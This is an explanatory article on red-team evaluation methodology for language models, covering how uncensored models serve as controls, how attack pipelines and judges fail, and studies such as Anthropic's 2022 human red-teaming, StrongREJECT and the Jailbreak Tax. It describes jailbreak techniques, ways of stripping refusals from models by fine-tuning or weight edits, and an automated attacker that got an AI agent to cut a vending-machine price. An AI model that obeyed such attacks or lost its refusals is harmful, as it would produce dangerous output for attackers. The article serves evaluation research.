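# Safety-Tuned and Uncensored Models as Controls in Red-Team Evaluations

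## Red-team tests, uncensored models and the purpose of a control

In a red-team evaluation of a language model, people or programs try to make the model produce output that it should not, such as malware or a harassing message. Developers use these tests to find and fix weaknesses before they release a model. Red-teamers used to mostly describe which tricks worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teamers now increasingly report a number, the attack success rate (ASR), which people use to claim that one system is safer than another.

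If testers try several hundred attacks and record zero successes, the model may be safe, or the test may be broken in a way that would give zero for any model. The result alone doesn't show which is true. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests disguised by an encoding, describes the problem in a discussion of defects found in its own software: "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default". A zero is also the result most people were hoping for, so it gives nobody a reason to look for a bug.

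Experimenters in other fields check a test by running it on a case whose answer they already know. For red-teaming, the obvious case is an uncensored model, meaning any model that refuses little, whether it never learned to refuse or somebody removed its refusals. A safety-tuned model is one that its developer has trained to refuse or deflect harmful requests. If both models score zero on the same test, the safety-tuned model's score is very weak evidence that it is safe.

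### The pipeline and the attack success rate

The pipeline is everything used to produce a model's score. It starts with a list of harmful goals. An attack turns each goal into a prompt, for instance by rewording it or adding text, and the target model answers the prompt. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether the answer counts as a success for the attacker. An aggregation rule then combines these verdicts into one score.

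In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, $P_i$ is a harmful goal, $\tau_i$ the attack's transformation of it, $L$ the target model and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With one attempt at each of $n$ goals,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau_i(P_i));\,P_i\big).$$

If the judge returns 1 for 30 of 200 goals, the ASR is 15%. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, averages in the same way over many test cases for a single behaviour. Other studies sample several responses per goal and have a scoring model pick the best one for the judge. They also call the result ASR, but it is a different quantity.

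The formula shows why a broken test tends towards zero. A term in the sum is 1 only if the goal arrives intact, the attack preserves it, the model produces text, and the judge recognises that text as compliance. If any of these steps fails, the term is 0, which is indistinguishable from the 0 for a refusal.

Part of a goal can be missing from the prompt. A hundred of the HarmBench behaviours are "contextual", meaning the request comes with an accompanying text, such as a voter's personal profile for tailored election disinformation. If a loading script dropped the profile, even a model that never refuses could not carry out the request.

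Disguising a harmful request can make it harmless or unreadable to the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's Gemini models, addresses the risk that automatic rewriting might turn a malicious prompt into a benign one. It compares each response with the one that a Gemini without safety training gave to the original request, and counts a success only if the new response was at least as harmful and got past the monitor. Encoding a prompt carries a similar risk, because a model that cannot decode it will fail to comply for reasons unrelated to safety.

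The target model may also return nothing, and the software may count this as good behaviour. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs in which language models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The software logged 91 refusals by Claude, Anthropic's model, but when the entries were read, all of them turned out to be error messages from an overloaded server. In a red-team evaluation, the same labelling would credit a model with 91 refusals it never made. Blank output can cause the same problem and is harder to notice. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis rather than safety, reports that 860 of 36,227 responses in one run were generation failures. Of these, 757 came from a single model whose records held token identifiers but no readable answer. All 860 scored zero. Somebody will probably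 question a zero that makes a model look bad at literary analysis, but a zero on a red-team test makes the model look safer and so is less likely to be questioned.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the target model was allowed to generate could change the ASR by up to 30% under the string-matching judges of earlier work, and that papers had not standardised this limit.

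The judge can also miss compliance. The first refusal judge used in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) wrongly classed some responses as refusals when they declined only in part, or declined and then gave general information about the harmful topic. The researchers rewrote its instructions. Judges also disagree with one another. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation between evaluators of only 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline responses.

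Average benchmark scores can mislead when a result is missing. The script behind *Safety for Whom?* (2026) averages whichever scores are present in a row of results, and the authors warn readers to compare only rows with the same components. For example, a model with harmful-response rates of 0%, 0% and 30% on three benchmarks has an average of 10%. If the third run crashes and leaves no score, the average becomes 0%.

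### Controls in the laboratory and the clinic

Laboratories run positive and negative controls alongside the samples they are studying. A working test must detect the effect in the positive control, where it is known to be present, and must not detect it in the negative control, where it is known to be absent.

The COVID-19 test from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is a good example. The test repeatedly copies selected stretches of genetic material, and a dye glows once there are enough copies. Two sets of reagents target the virus, and a third targets a human gene that any swab from a person should contain. CDC (2023) instructs laboratories to include a positive and a negative control in every run. The positive control is synthetic genetic material that must glow with all three sets, and the negative control is plain water, which must glow with none. If either control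 gives the wrong result, the laboratory discards the run and repeats it, whatever the patients' samples showed. *Test validity, data interpretation and assay limitations* (Mulders, 2021) gives the same rule for assays in general, which are invalid if even one positive control comes out negative or one negative control comes out positive.

CDC's test also checks each patient's sample for a human gene. If the test detects the human gene but not the virus, the laboratory reports the virus as not detected. If it detects neither, the result is "invalid", because the swabbing or the extraction may have failed. Red-team pipelines often have no such category, so they record a missing response the same way as a refusal.

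In February 2020, tests on water exposed faults in CDC's first coronavirus test kits. CDC began sending out the kits on 5 February, and within days several state laboratories reported a glow where there was no virus. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, later reran reagents from that lot on water. One viral component, which CDC has since dropped from the test, gave a signal in 97% of the water reactions, and another did so in 2%. The first had a design flaw that let its own ingredients bind to each other and set off the dye, and the second was contaminated. Patients' samples alone could not have exposed either fault, because a glow from a patient's sample might have been caused by the virus.

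Drug trials use a closely related idea called assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines it as "the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". The European regulator, EMA, marks its version of the guideline, *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, as current.

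Finding a difference between two treatments shows that a trial could detect one, but finding no difference leaves that open. If a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have detected a drug that does. The FDA's remedy is to add a third group of patients, who receive a treatment already known to be effective. If that treatment beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the failure is due to the drug rather than the trial. If neither beats the placebo, the trial was not sensitive enough to test the new drug.

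The guideline's passage on side effects is the closest to red-teaming. If a company wants to show that its drug does not cause some harm, the guideline requires it to know that the trial would have detected the harm had there been any. FDA says such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause that harm. The guideline also notes that most errors blur differences, so researchers who hope to find no difference have much less reason to look for errors than researchers who hope to find one. A developer testing its own safety-tuned model is also hoping to find no difference.

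### Controls for a language model

In a red-team test, the forbidden output corresponds to the harm, and the safety-tuned model corresponds to the drug under study. The uncensored model is the positive control, the treatment known to cause the harm. The placebo would be a program that answers every prompt with the same refusal. It can never comply, so its true ASR is zero, and any measured ASR above zero is a false alarm.

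*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes such false alarms in a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. On reading, most turned out to be well-formed refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scorer had matched. The survey estimates that the pattern-matching scorers shipped with most such tools fire on about 30% of benign replies. If refusals set them off equally often, a program that refused every request would get an ASR of about 30%. Running that program takes minutes and would expose the fault.

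Harmless prompts provide a second kind of negative control, since the judge should classify ordinary answers to them as harmless. Mazeika and colleagues use a version of this control when they give random benign paragraphs to candidate judges. Harmless prompts sent to the safety-tuned model also show that it is reachable and answering, much like the human gene control in the COVID-19 test. An uncensored model can't show this if it runs on the testers' own machine while the safety-tuned model runs on a developer's server. If that server returned overload errors, the positive control would still score high, and the testers could mistake the gap between the two models for evidence of safety.

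Harmless prompts also reveal when a model refuses everything, but they need a plain-text baseline. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* gives the example of a model that refuses 99% of encoded harmless requests. If it refuses 10% of harmless requests in plain text, the encoding itself is triggering refusals, so the model's resistance to encoded attacks is weak evidence that it recognises harm. If it already refuses 95% in plain text, the encoding has almost no effect.

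| Control | Expected result | A different result points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncensored model, harmful goals | High ASR | Damaged prompts, blank outputs, a judge that misses compliance, or a control model too weak for the task |
| Program that always refuses, harmful goals | ASR of zero | A judge that counts refusals as successes |
| Safety-tuned model, harmless prompts | Ordinary answers, none marked harmful | Failed calls, blanket refusal, or a judge that flags harmless text |

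The safety-tuned model is not a valid negative control, even though it is the "safe" half of the pair. A control needs a known answer, and the safety-tuned model's true jailbreak rate is what the test is meant to find. A team that assumed the rate was zero would have to treat every real jailbreak as a false alarm, and might adjust the judge until it stopped flagging them.

Running the uncensored model in the same batch as the tested model takes less work than proving that the batch is comparable to those in earlier papers, where other models had a high ASR on the same benchmark. The FDA accepts past trials that reliably distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones as evidence of a new trial's assay sensitivity, but only if the new trial has a closely similar design and is run to a high standard. The effect of output length on ASR suggests that two red-team pipelines can easily differ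 in an important way without anyone noticing.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) make this kind of contrast a condition for trusting a scoring tool. Because a tool may measure nothing relevant to safety, they require it first to separate two models that match in capability but differ in safety. They conclude only that a passing tool's scores respond to the behaviour of the model under test, and leave open whether the scores reflect safety in a particular use.

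A strong positive control also doesn't show whether a test can detect faint signals. CDC separately measured how dilute a sample could be before its test began to miss the virus, and set the limit at the lowest concentration detected in at least 19 of 20 repeats. An uncensored model that complies readily and at length is like a very concentrated sample. A safety-tuned model that slips may apologize and then give only a partial answer, which a judge could miss even if it recognizes full compliance every time.

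### Kinds of uncensored model

Uncensored models come from different stages of building a chat model. A developer first trains a network to predict text, producing a base model. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety training, often mixed in with this step, teaches the assistant to recognize and decline harmful requests. Later training or an edit to the model's weights, the numbers that the network learned, can remove this refusal behavior.

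A base model shares its architecture, its pre-training and therefore most of its knowledge with the safety-tuned model derived from it, but it does not behave like an assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions or unrelated text, which a judge will not count as compliance. It may also return nothing. In the original run of *The LALA Benchmark*, 22 of the 41 blank responses came from Ministral 3 14B Base, though the reason is not fully clear from the records. A low ASR for a base model is therefore hard to interpret, which is a problem for a positive control.

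A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It shares its safety-tuned partner's base model and conversational manner, so the judge sees answers in a familiar form. Google's baseline responses came from a model of this kind, a Gemini without safety training. Google has not released it. Developers usually keep such models private, so outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's account of the comparison.

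Outsiders can instead fine-tune a model, or train it further, on conversations that contain no refusals. If they start from a base model, the result never learned to refuse. If they start from a safety-tuned model, the new training wears the refusals away. Either way, the model shares its starting weights with its partner but differs in whatever else the new data taught it, including tone, response length and subject knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which used a benchmark of harmful questions in 44 categories, states two effects in its title. The first is why this method yields an uncensored model, and the second is a reason for caution about that model's scores.

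An abliterated model is a safety-tuned model whose weights somebody has edited to suppress refusal. It has the same architecture, size and training history as the original, including the safety training. Gautam and colleagues chose this kind for their contrast and describe it as matched in capability, with only the refusal behaviour removed. In principle that makes it the closest partner of the four, but how well an edit can remove refusal without changing other behaviour has to be measured. Making an abliterated model requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot make one from a model that its developer offers only through a server.

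## Human attackers against plain and safety-trained models, 2022

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to make its language models misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their study was an early large red-team comparison that included a model without safety training, which they describe as a "baseline or control model". The models are long out of date, but anyone who uses human attackers to compare two models still faces the same design problems.

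### The experiment

The attackers were crowdworkers, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. They were told to chat with an AI assistant about topics of their own choosing and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Each conversation counts as one attack, for a total of 38,961.

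The assistant ran on one of twelve systems, made up of four conditions at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

- The plain model was a base model that saw one example of a dialogue, just enough to make it answer like an assistant.
- The prompted model was the same base model with fourteen examples of an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless.
- In rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, a scoring model ranked them by harmlessness, and the attacker saw only the two least harmful.
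- For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the researchers trained the prompted model further to write replies that the same scoring model rated highly.

The scoring model had learned from the attackers' choices between pairs of replies from the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. Training it took a lot of data, so nearly half of the attacks in the study were on the prompted model.

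### Results by condition and size

The researchers measured success in two ways. Attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. The scoring model also rated every assistant reply, and the researchers kept the lowest score from each conversation, which marked the most harmful reply.

Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, later sorted the conversations by harmlessness score and counted how many from each condition fell in the most harmful fifth and the least harmful fifth. The shares below are their counts divided by the number of attacks. If the four conditions had been equally harmful, every share would be about 20%.

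| Condition | Attacks, 2.7B | Attacks, 13B | Attacks, 52B | Share in most harmful fifth | Share in least harmful fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | 27% | 7% |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | 28% | 6% |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | 0.6% | 62% |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | 2% | 45% |

Rejection sampling and RLHF were clearly safer than the plain model on this measure, but the prompted model was not. By comparing it with the plain model, the researchers could see that the fourteen examples had made no discernible difference. Without that control, the prompted model would have looked like the weakest of three safety measures.

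The shares combine results from all three model sizes. Ganguli and colleagues found that the average score hardly changed with size for the plain, prompted and rejection-sampling systems. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they scored the same as the rejection-sampling system. At that size, the plain model even looked less harmful than the prompted one.

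These scores are circular because the same model chose the replies in rejection sampling, supplied the training signal for RLHF, and graded both systems. If it wrongly gave high scores to some kind of harmful reply, both systems would tend to produce such replies and score well.

The attackers' own ratings avoid this problem. They also show that models with rejection sampling were hard to attack and that the prompt made no discernible difference. However, they show no clear trend with model size, so the finding that larger RLHF models were safer depends on the scoring model.

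The researchers also thought that the model with rejection sampling tended to be harmless by being evasive. Testing it on harmless prompts would have shown how much of its lead came from evading questions in general.

### Random assignment and blinding

The researchers assigned attackers to models at random and did not tell them which model they faced.

Random assignment matters because attackers varied in skill. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better than others at getting harmful replies. If the best attackers had favoured the plain model, it would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to its training. Randomising leaves such an imbalance to chance, but because so few people wrote most of the attacks, chance could still matter more than one would expect from 38,961 attacks.

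Ganguli and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression that allows for differences between attackers. In simplified notation, the outcome of attack $i$ is

$$y_i = \beta_{c(i),s(i)} + u_{a(i)} + \gamma h_i + \delta m_{a(i)} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the condition $c$ at size $s$, $u$ is the skill of attacker $a$, $h$ scores how harmful the attacker's stated plan was, $m$ marks workers from Mechanical Turk, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The main results held.

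Rejection sampling and RLHF both required the scoring model, which required attacks on the prompted model, so some of those attacks must have happened before the two safer systems existed. Random assignment could not have covered all four conditions then. Attackers may have improved with practice in the meantime, and the regression's single skill term per person does not capture that.

Blinding keeps knowledge of a model's training from biasing the attackers' effort and ratings. An attacker who knows that a model is safety-trained may give up early, or see it as a challenge and try harder. The attackers also rated their own success, and if they knew which model they faced, they might count the same borderline reply as a success against a safety-trained model but a failure against a plain one.

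Even when the model's label is hidden, an attacker who meets two polite deflections in a row can guess that the model has safeguards. Blinding therefore works much better for the first message of a conversation than for the fourth. Drug trials have the same problem when a drug has noticeable side effects, and some ask patients to guess which treatment they got. Red-teamers could ask attackers to guess which model they got, but if the safety training works at all, many of them will probably guess right.

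Hiding a model's name can still keep its reputation from influencing how people attack it. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, hid the names of all 22 models in a month-long public challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4%.

Attackers change what they do once they notice resistance. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to make models break higher-priority instructions. They made an average of 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini and 52 against a hardened version of it. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original and 12% against the hardened version, a threefold difference. Per attempt, the success rates were 1.5% and 0.4%, a nearly fourfold difference. Some of the extra attempts may only reflect that people stop once they succeed, but either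 way the two models were not tested under the same conditions.

Burden and colleagues suggest that attackers in the 2022 conversations also adapted to better defences. They used a language model to estimate how much information the attackers' messages contained, and found that models with safety measures tended to face more very complex attacks, both successful and failed. The evidence is indirect, because the estimate for each message takes into account the preceding conversation, including the model's replies, which also differed between models.

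### Live attacks and replayed prompts

With live attackers, then, a difference in ASR reflects both how the models respond to an attack and which attacks they face. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of an online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password, makes this explicit in its notation, which treats each player's session as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the defence.

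The same idea can split the gap in two. Let $P_U$ be the attacks that people write when they face the uncensored model $U$, and $P_S$ the attacks they write when they face the safety-tuned model $S$. Let $A(M,P)$ be the ASR of model $M$ on attacks from $P$. Then

$$A(U,P_U)-A(S,P_S)=\big[A(U,P_U)-A(S,P_U)\big]-\big[A(S,P_S)-A(S,P_U)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the two models on identical attacks. The second is what attackers gain by adapting to the safety-tuned model. Suppose attacks written against the uncensored model succeed 60% of the time on that model and 5% of the time when replayed on the safety-tuned one. Attackers who work directly on the safety-tuned model succeed 20% of the time. The gap between the models is then 55 points with replayed attacks and 40 points with live attacks, and adaptation accounts for the 15-point difference.

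Anthropic's prompted model may be a real case of this. In the company's earlier tests with fixed prompts, the fourteen examples reduced toxic output, especially in the largest models, but live attackers found no difference between the prompted model and the plain one. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a determined person in conversation. The two tests also measured different outcomes, so adaptation is not the only possible explanation.

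Replaying fixed prompts gives both models the same input, which allows an item-by-item comparison. It works best for single messages, since an attacker's third message may respond to something that only the first model said.

The source of the prompts also affects the results. Prompts written against an uncensored model can be blunt, because blunt requests are enough, and a safety-tuned model will look very safe on them. If the test set instead contains only attacks that worked on the safety-tuned model, that model starts with an ASR near 100% and may look worse than its uncensored counterpart.

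*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and Huang, 2021) reports a bias of this kind in tests of language understanding. Test sets that people had built to fool a particular model lowered that model's scores disproportionately. The researchers also filtered test sets for difficulty using each of 18 models, and found that the ranking of the tested models could change depending on which model was used as the filter.

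The 2022 attacks have since become a fixed test. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from a Stanford lab, describes scores for 81 models on 995 of the prompts, with a classifier as judge. It lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models well. Newer models may be safer, but developers could also have trained on the attacks, which have been public since August 2022.

A recent OpenAI experiment shows that replayed and live attacks can give different results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) replayed attacks from a 2025 human contest on GPT-5.6. These were prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The judge recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the judge was wrong, so none of the attacks had succeeded. An automated attacker that could adapt to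 GPT-5.6 did succeed in the same kind of scenario, but in fewer than 4% of attempts.

### How far raters agreed

On average, the 2022 attackers called about 35% of their attacks successful. To see whether other people agreed, the researchers took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate each transcript on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

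$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is the observed agreement between pairs of raters and $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (a rating of 3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. They call this "poor to fair agreement".

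If the disagreement is mostly random, it makes differences between conditions harder to detect. That matters little for the large gap between the plain model and rejection sampling, but it could hide a small benefit from the prompt.

Some successes were also hard to judge. The researchers did not know whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell a working recipe from a useless one. They found that some of the private addresses attackers extracted did not exist.

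### What has changed since

Ganguli and colleagues used human attackers and left the comparison with automated ones for later. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* still described humans as often the most effective adversaries. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, had found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios from the 2025 contest. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

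An automated attacker avoids some of the problems with the human attackers of 2022. It can start on each model with no memory of the last one, and testers can give it the same number of queries each time. However, it still adapts to each model. When an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine models, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others.

Red-team results also depend on the choice of attacker. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests, but the round on a third model, Fable 5.1, used a different attacker from the earlier rounds. A difference in results between Fable 5.1 and the other two models could therefore come from the model or the attacker.

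Models have largely replaced the human raters too. The same study used model judges from five companies and counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges agreed. By that standard, fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model.

Attackers' goals have changed the most since 2022. The most common attacks then sought discriminatory or hateful text, and none asked for harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code. Red-teamers now also test how models act when they have tools. GPT-Red, for example, got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. A plain model from 2022 could produce an insult as easily as a safety-trained one, but an uncensored control in a test of harmful actions must also be able to carry out those actions.

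## Using an uncensored model to separate willingness from ability

A model gives a harmful answer only if it is willing and able to, and an attack can change both. If an attacker disguises a harmful request with a cipher, a safety-tuned model may not recognise it as harmful and so may not refuse. But the model also has to decode the cipher, and if it does that badly, its answer will be useless. A judge that only looks for refusals counts the useless answer as a success for the attacker.

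An uncensored model helps separate an attack's effect on willingness from its effect on ability. The model is willing to answer before any attack, so if its answers get worse under attack, the attack has probably reduced its ability rather than its willingness.

### Empty jailbreaks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined a published claim that translating requests into a rarely spoken language worked as a jailbreak 43% of the time on GPT-4. They reran one example, a request for instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 did not refuse, but it gave useless answers that advised the reader to plan the device, gather materials, put it together and test it. The paper that made the claim had printed only the start of such an answer.

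Souly and colleagues built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, to catch empty answers like these. It has 313 forbidden prompts and a judge that scores how useful each response is. The prompts ask for things that a person with internet access could write up well within an hour, so a moderately capable model that is willing to answer should be able to. The judge is a language model that decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

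$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. A vague but fairly convincing answer, rated 0.25 and 0.75, scores 0.5.

To check the judge, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to prompts that used 17 kinds of attack. Few of these attacks worked on the three safety-tuned models they first chose, so they added Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B with its safety training removed. Dolphin often gave detailed harmful answers. It was in effect a positive control for the judges, because without it they would have had few harmful responses to detect.

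Searching for stock refusal phrases, a common method at the time, overestimated success by 0.48 on average compared with the human ratings, while the StrongREJECT judge overestimated it by 0.01. The phrase search also ranked attacks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated strongest tended to be among the weaker ones.

### Dolphin under attack

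The researchers then ran 37 attacks on all 313 prompts against the safety-tuned models GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most attacks scored poorly. On GPT-4o, the best attack averaged 0.74, and only 11 averaged 0.20 or more. A low score could mean that the model still refused or that it answered badly, and the researchers could not tell which from these models' scores alone.

So they ran the same attacks on Dolphin, using the same 313 prompts. They reasoned that Dolphin was already willing to answer, so any difference in its scores between attacks must come from a difference in its ability. For each attack, they compared Dolphin's average score with the share of the three safety-tuned models' responses that were not refusals. The attacks that prevented the most refusals tended to lower Dolphin's score.

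The paper shows this as a scatter plot with one point per attack, but its text doesn't report Dolphin's scores for individual attacks or a statistic for the strength of the trend. The experiment is therefore evidence that the trade-off exists, but it gives little idea of how large it is.

Part of the trend may also come from using the phrase search to measure refusals, because a garbled answer contains no refusal phrases. An attack that reduced every model to gibberish would therefore appear to stop refusals very well, and it would also give Dolphin a terrible score. A few attacks like that could produce a downward trend even if getting past refusals did not itself reduce a model's ability. The trend would still be a good reason to distrust the phrase search, but it would be weaker evidence that attacks have to reduce a model's ability to make it more willing.

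The assumption about Dolphin's willingness is also only approximately true, since uncensored models still refuse some requests.

Attacks can affect a model's ability to answer in several ways. Some restrict the form of the answer, which would make almost any model's answer worse. If an attack bans long words, for example, a fall in Dolphin's score is a reasonable guide to the attack's effect on GPT-4o. In other attacks, a second model rewrites the request and may lose the original question. Ciphers require decoding, which some models do much better than others, so a fall in Dolphin's score is a poor guide to how a cipher affects GPT-4o.

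### Attacks on harmless questions

Souly and colleagues also tested the ability of a safety-tuned model, GPT-4o, directly by applying the attacks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The attacks that best stopped refusals on forbidden prompts again tended to lower the score. The first version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that some attacks lowered GPT-4's score from 78% to 35%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

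Each test makes up for a weakness of the other. Dolphin answered the forbidden prompts themselves but is not one of the models under study, while GPT-4o is one of those models but answered harmless questions instead. The GPT-4o test also assumes that the model will not refuse harmless questions under attack, but refusals can't explain the fall from 78% to 35% because the calculation excludes responses that did not pick a valid option.

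Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to use the same model and the same questions throughout. They took models that answer maths and biology questions willingly and made them refuse, either by instruction or by further training. The original model then acts as the uncensored control, and the questions have known answers, so nobody has to judge how good a harmful answer is. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost under attack:

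$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the original}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original}}.$$

Accuracy under attack covers only the questions that the model did not refuse. Suppose the original gets 90% right. Under attack, the refusing version answers 80% of the questions and gets 45% of those right. The tax is then 50%, and the refusals do not count toward it. This separates ability from willingness, but the tax will look too small if the model mostly answers the easier questions.

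Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little, while having another model rewrite the request reduced maths accuracy by up to 92%. The attacks that barely reduced accuracy also show that making the models refuse had removed little of their ability, because an attack could not have restored ability the models had lost.

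Having another model rewrite the prompt was one of the most effective approaches in the StrongREJECT tests, so the two studies seem to disagree about this method. Differences between their tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Changing a single number in a maths problem ruins it, but a request for a persuasive fake news story still works after a lot of rewording. How much an attack reduces a model's ability therefore depends on the task as well as the attack.

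For one set of questions, the researchers left the model unchanged and reworded school maths problems to be about bombs and other alarming things. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of them. To make sure the odd wording had not made the problems harder, the researchers also wrote versions about things such as unicorns, and kept only the problems whose unicorn version the model solved.

### A worked example with four scores

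Testing two models with and without an attack gives four scores. The numbers below are invented. The judge counts only useful answers as successes.

| Model | Direct request | Same request under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-tuned | 2% | 30% |
| Uncensored | 95% | 60% |

With direct requests, the uncensored model scores 95% and the safety-tuned model 2%. The pipeline can therefore detect harmful answers to these requests, so the safety-tuned model's low score means that it gives almost none.

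The attack lowers the uncensored model's score by 35 points. If that model is still willing to answer everything, the whole drop is due to lost ability.

The attack raises the safety-tuned model's score by 28 points. It makes the model answer more requests but may also make the answers worse, in which case the 28 points understate how far the attack weakened the model's refusals.

Under attack, the uncensored model scores 60% and the safety-tuned model scores 30%. If the attack left both equally able to answer, the 30-point gap is due to the safety-tuned model still refusing some requests.

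It is tempting to add the 35 lost points back to the safety-tuned model's score, but that would be a mistake, because a model that scores 2% on direct requests has no 35 points to lose. It makes more sense to multiply. Let $w$ be the share of requests that a model is willing to answer and $a$ the share of those answers that are useful, so that its score is $w \times a$. If the uncensored model is always willing, its score under attack is simply its ability, $a_U = 0.60$. If the safety-tuned model has the same ability, then

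$$w_S=\frac{0.30}{a_S}=\frac{0.30}{0.60}=0.50.$$

On this reading, the attack got the safety-tuned model to answer half of the requests. The same calculation for direct requests gives 2/95, or about 2%. The attack therefore raised the model's willingness from about 2% to 50%, a much bigger failure of the safety training than the 30% score suggests.

All of this depends on $a_S$ being equal to $a_U$, and the four scores cannot show whether it is. Other values give very different answers:

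| Safety-tuned model's ability under attack | Share of requests it answered |
| --- | --- |
| 86% | 35% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% |

The same four scores fit both the first row, where the safety-tuned model refused about two thirds of the requests, and the last row, where it refused none and its score was low only because its answers were poor. Testers who wrongly assume that the two models have equal ability misestimate willingness by a factor of $a_S/a_U$.

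Harmless questions can help check the assumption. Suppose the attack lowers the safety-tuned model's accuracy on harmless questions from 90% to 81%, so that it keeps nine tenths of its ability. If the model would match the uncensored model's 95% on direct requests when willing, its ability under attack is about 86%, which is the first row of the table. This estimate also assumes that the attack reduces ability by the same proportion on harmful requests as on harmless ones.

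Testers should also look at which requests the safety-tuned model answered. If the attack worked only on easy requests, the answers may be good just because the requests were easy. A fairer estimate of ability would use the uncensored model's score on those same requests.

### Counting attempts as successes

Another approach is to keep ability out of the score. HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, so malicious code written on request counts even if it is full of errors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate what a model is capable of from how well its safety measures work.

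In the invented example, an uncensored model that attempted every request would score 100% with or without the attack. The safety-tuned model's score would then measure its willingness directly, with no need to assume that the two models were equally able.

The score still partly depends on ability. Vague or very short responses do not count, and a request for code requires actual code rather than a description. A model that can't decode a cipher would also look safe.

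HarmBench's copyright requests are an exception because ability does count. A model succeeds only if it reproduces the protected text, which the software checks by matching. For other requests, Mazeika and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its resistance to attack within a family of models. For copyright requests, the largest models had a higher ASR. They suspect that smaller models could not reproduce the text. Under this stricter standard, a small model can look safer than a large one because it has memorised less.

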